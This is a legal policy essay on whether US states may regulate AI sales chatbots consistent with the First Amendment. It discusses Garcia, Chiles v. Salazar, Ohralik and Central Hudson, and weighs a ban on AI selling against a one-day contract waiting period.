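A company that sells through AI could ask a US court to strike down any of these rules under the First Amendment. The court would probably ask whether the AI's words are protected speech, then whether the rule restricts speech or conduct, then whether the speech is commercial. Each answer changes how much the state has to prove.

### Whether AI output is speech, and whose

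Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output is speech. Futurism reports that she thought the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

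A legislator should not rely much on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Conway ruled on an early motion, other courts don't have to follow her ruling, and the parties later settled. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory". Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early wins like Garcia's may give false hope to people bringing similar suits.

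In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance on that question. It is also at issue in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, where the widow of a man who died argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

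Writers who deny that AI output is speech often argue that a chatbot isn't trying to communicate anything. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2021 article in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as stitching together likely sequences of words "without any reference to meaning". Even if that is true, a lender that instructs a chatbot to sell a loan is trying to communicate an offer, just as it would be if it printed a leaflet. This argument is therefore weaker for sales chatbots than for companion chatbots that nobody has told what to say.

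On the other side, AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says Conway's ruling "misses the mark". Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, and that treating it that way has better results than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give.

If a sales pitch is the company's speech, the company should also answer for it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants courts to hold AI companies accountable for the harm their products cause. Courts can do so without deciding that the output is not speech. In July 2026, for example, Google failed to end the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation lawsuit over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The First Amendment has long allowed courts to punish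 defamation.

States could also draw an argument from a ruling on social media. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the court protected decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. A state might argue that a chatbot that adapts to its user is also a mirror, but that would describe a sales chatbot poorly, because it adapts to the customer in order to sell what the seller has chosen.

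The debate may matter less than it seems, because listeners have First Amendment rights too. Conway herself found that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to a news report published by the Free Speech Center. Since *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*, the Supreme Court has protected commercial speech largely for the buyer's sake. Someone who asks a chatbot about a loan has an interest in the answer whether a person or a machine wrote it, so legislators should assume that the First Amendment applies.

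Listeners' rights don't always favor the seller, though. A customer who has turned down an offer has little interest in hearing it again, and a company can hardly use her right to information to justify hiding a sponsor from her.

### Speech or conduct after *Chiles v. Salazar*

In *Ohralik*, Justice Powell gave solicitation less protection partly because he saw it as a business transaction in which speech was a "subordinate component". A recent decision makes that argument much harder to use.

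Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. A 2019 state law prohibited counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Chiles asked for an injunction, but the lower courts refused because they thought the law regulated professional conduct and restricted speech only incidentally.

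On March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Kaley Chiles, a counselor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that her speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that". Colorado let her express one view about sexuality to a young client but not the opposite view. The Court treats such viewpoint discrimination as the most suspect kind of speech restriction. It sent the case back because the lower courts had applied too lenient a standard, and it did not decide whether the law could survive strict scrutiny.

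Gorsuch explained that a law can avoid strict scrutiny if it restricts speech only because the speech is closely tied to unlawful conduct, such as a sale of contraband. A law can also avoid it by regulating conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, so a ban on outdoor fires can be enforced against a protester who burns a flag. A ban on AI sales talk fits neither description well. Buying a phone warranty is legal, and the ban applies because of what the AI is talking about.

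Colorado also compared its law to malpractice suits. Gorsuch answered that a patient who sues for malpractice has to prove an injury, whereas Colorado could punish a counselor just for expressing a view. Ohio's solicitation rules also required no proof of injury, so this part of the opinion makes a preventive rule harder to defend. A critic writing for SCOTUSblog objects that a state should be able to act before the harm occurs, which was Powell's position in 1978.

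States can't easily defend a restriction by claiming that high-pressure persuasion has never had full protection. Gorsuch refused to let Colorado combine separate legal traditions into one broad new exception. A state that combined undue influence law, cooling-off periods and the rules on lawyers' solicitation would face the same objection.

### The concurrence and the dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with Gorsuch but wrote that a law that restricted speech on a subject without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". She noted that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny when there was no realistic danger that the government was suppressing ideas.

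Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, listed existing laws that she thought the decision put at risk, including one that forbids Colorado counselors to exercise undue influence on a client. Kagan replied in a footnote that quite a few of the laws on Jackson's list do not favor a viewpoint, and so might get less strict review. She did not say which ones, but the ban on undue influence seems a good candidate because it applies whatever the counselor is urging the client to do.

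Jackson thought even the apparently neutral laws required the state to take a view about good care. She would have applied a lenient test if the state was trying to regulate medical treatment and restricted speech only as a by-product. Powell's reasoning in *Ohralik* would fit her approach easily, since Ohio was trying to regulate how lawyers obtain cases. But no other justice joined her.

The disagreement between Kagan and Jackson matters for how a restriction is drafted. A law that let chatbots warn people against high-interest loans but not recommend them would prompt the objection that the state was favoring one viewpoint, while a rule against repeating any offer after a refusal would not raise that objection.

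### What is left of *Ohralik*

None of the three opinions in *Chiles* mentions *Ohralik*. The Supreme Court has not overruled *Ohralik*, so lower courts must still follow it when a lawyer solicits an injured stranger at her bedside, but they don't have to extend it to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that *Chiles* disrupts the framework courts have used to discipline professionals, including lawyers, for bad advice.

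Powell's view of solicitation still makes sense where a rule applies to the transaction itself. After *Chiles*, Ohio's rule against a lawyer recommending himself is hard to describe as anything but a restriction on speech. Its rule against accepting the resulting work is closer to a rule about conduct, although it applied only because of what the lawyer had said beforehand. Similarly, a state that limits when an AI seller may take a customer's money has a stronger argument that it is regulating conduct than a state that limits what the AI may say.

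The weaker protection for commercial speech separately supports *Ohralik*. Gorsuch discussed commercial speech only when describing disclosure rules, which he said courts generally review less strictly. Colorado's law concerned what Chiles said during therapy, not how she advertised it, so the Court had no reason to revisit the *Central Hudson* test. A state defending a rule on AI sales should therefore rely on that test rather than claim that a sales conversation is mostly conduct.

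### Sales pitches and sponsored advice

A lender's chatbot that offers a loan is proposing a transaction, so its pitch is commercial speech and the *Central Hudson* test applies. Advice with a hidden sponsor is harder to classify. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom manufacturer wanted to mail pamphlets, including one that mostly discussed sexually transmitted disease. The Supreme Court treated them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to products and served the company's economic interest. It said that none of these facts alone would necessarily have been enough.

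When an AI companion recommends a loan because the lender pays its maker, the recommendation refers to a product and the company has an economic interest in it, which are two features of commercial speech. The company could argue that the recommendation does not look like an advertisement. It might lose the case even if the court agreed, because that same feature may mislead the user, and misleading commercial speech fails the first step of *Central Hudson*.

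When the companion gives unpaid advice in the same conversation, such as explaining how compound interest works or suggesting that the user ask a brother for help, nobody is proposing a sale. *Chiles* suggests that a restriction on such advice would face strict scrutiny, so the rule has to apply only to the paid recommendation.

The law professor Daniel Halberstam, whose work Jackson relied on, offers a way to justify such a rule. According to Michigan Law, he would let the state regulate professionals' speech to clients as long as the regulation supports the client's reliable access to expert knowledge, which a ban on secret payments does. But his theory is about learned professions with recognized duties, and a companion app has no such role unless a legislature creates one.

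### Politics, charity and the wrong kind of evidence

Payment does not turn political persuasion into commercial speech. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Colorado law that made it a crime to pay people to collect signatures for a ballot petition. The justices objected that the law limited one-on-one conversation, which they thought might be the most effective way to discuss politics. The effectiveness of face-to-face conversation, which had counted against the lawyer in *Ohralik*, was a reason to protect the speaker in *Meyer*.

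Paid fundraisers for charity also get strong protection. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down North Carolina's limits on professional fundraisers' fees and a rule that made them tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court thought the commercial and charitable parts of an appeal were too intertwined to treat separately. But it suggested that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals, so a state could probably make an AI fundraiser reveal who is paying for it. Limiting how well it argues would be much riskier legally, as one would also expect from *Primus*.

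This leaves states with the wrong kind of evidence. The largest experiments on AI persuasion measured political opinions, which is understandable because researchers worry about elections and can measure an opinion with a single question. But states have the least power to restrict political speech, and because such speech is meant to change minds, evidence that an AI changes voters' minds does not show that it has done anything wrong.

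The legal case for a restriction is strongest for sales, where the research is thinner. The main shopping experiment used free books and did not test a persuasive written advertisement. Companies that sell through chatbots could produce far better evidence from their own customers, but they have little reason to publish it. States may rely on studies from other places, but inferring that a customer will regret a loan because someone else changed their opinion about immigration is a much bigger step.

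### A general ban on paid live AI persuasion

A state that banned companies from using live AI conversation to sell anything to consumers would have to exempt political campaigns and charities. Otherwise the ban would face strict scrutiny, and courts would almost certainly strike it down.

At the first step of *Central Hudson*, the state could argue that AI selling is more likely to deceive than to inform. It would point out that most shoppers in the book experiment did not notice the chatbot's bias, and that persuasive models sometimes make many false claims. This evidence would help the state's case against some chatbots, but the ban would also cover an accurate chatbot with a clearly labeled sponsor, so the court would probably go on to the next step.

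The Court accepted in *Edenfield* that preventing undue pressure is a substantial interest, but the state has to describe that interest carefully. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. Vermont had passed the law partly because it thought the marketing influenced doctors too much. Justice Kennedy wrote that the "fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". He made an exception for circumstances far from those in Vermont, and a grieving customer's circumstances do differ from a doctor's. Still, a state would lose if it complained only that AI is too persuasive, so it should say that it wants to prevent undue pressure rather than persuasion.

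The third step requires the ban to reduce that harm to a material degree. The state could cite the book experiment, in which sales talk had a large effect. The company would cite the vaccination trial, in which a leaflet did about as well as a chatbot. It would also argue that the ban still lets a human salesman read out whatever an AI writes for him.

The ban is weakest at the fourth step. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), which concerned housewares parties in college dormitories, the Court required only a reasonable fit between a rule and its purpose, not the least restrictive rule possible. But in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), it also said that restricting speech must be a "last—not first—resort". A state could instead require disclosure, make chatbots stop after a refusal, or delay the contract, all of which would still let a borrower ask questions at midnight.

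To defend a general ban, the state would need both the delay test and the comparison between chat and page to indicate pressure, even when the chatbot discloses its sponsor and accepts a refusal. It would also need the same result for many kinds of product, because the ban covers smoke alarms as well as loans, and even strong evidence about loans would support only a rule about loans.

### A one-day wait before the contract binds

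Suppose a state provides that a contract sold by live AI does not bind the buyer until a day after she receives the written terms. The state would first argue that this rule does not restrict speech, because it changes only the legal effect of the buyer's agreement and does not limit what the chatbot can say. States have always decided when a contract becomes binding. After *Chiles*, this argument is much safer than calling the sales talk conduct.

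The company would reply that the wait applies only when an AI does the talking, since a customer who fills in a web form for the same loan is bound immediately. The state therefore burdens one way of speaking, and the Court in *Sorrell* was suspicious of laws that burden particular speakers. A state could avoid this objection by delaying every consumer loan, however the lender sells it, but that would also delay loans to many people whom nobody had pressured.

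If the court accepted the company's point, it would apply *Central Hudson*. The analysis under the first two steps would be much the same as for the ban.

The case for a waiting period is weakest at the third step. A wait gives people time, but the state has to show that the time improves their decisions. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested still had an effect after five weeks, so many buyers may be just as persuaded the next morning. Sovern's survey does not settle this either, because it was about rights to cancel, and none of the experiments on AI persuasion tested a wait.

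A delay test could supply the missing evidence, but the state should include human sellers in it. If customers regret buying from humans as often as from AI, the state will struggle to explain why the waiting period applies only to AI sellers.

Florida won with poor evidence in *Went For It*, where the challengers did not rebut it, but states should not count on that happening again. A large AI company could pay for its own experiments and hire experts to criticize the state's evidence.

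The wait does best at the fourth step. The Supreme Court upheld Florida's 30-day limit on lawyers' letters, and a one-day wait doesn't stop anyone from saying or hearing anything. The fit is even closer if the rule exempts small purchases and customers with emergencies.

The sample rule also allows the company only to answer questions during the wait. That does restrict speech, and the company could fairly ask why it may not send a truthful reminder. The restriction is easier to defend than a ban because it lasts a day and applies to one deal. Still, a legislature should put it in a separate clause so that a court could strike it down and keep the wait.

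### How each side should argue

The company's lawyer should focus on the customer rather than on the rights of machines. AI seems to persuade people mainly by giving them more information, and in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* the Court refused to assume that informed people choose badly. A person who can't afford a financial adviser may get her only clear explanation of a loan from a chatbot. If a lender may sell her the loan immediately through a leaflet, the state should have to explain why it may not do so through a chatbot that gives her the same facts and answers her questions. This is a very strong argument against a general ban and a respectable one against a waiting period that applies only to AI.

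The state's lawyer should concede that the information is valuable and defend only the wait. The customer can still talk to the chatbot for as long as she wants. During the wait, she can show the terms to her brother, ask another lender for a price, or think it over. If the chatbot has informed her, she will probably still want the loan the next day. The company can fairly object that some satisfied customers will forget to come back. The state could answer by letting the company send one reminder, with the terms attached and a button to accept.
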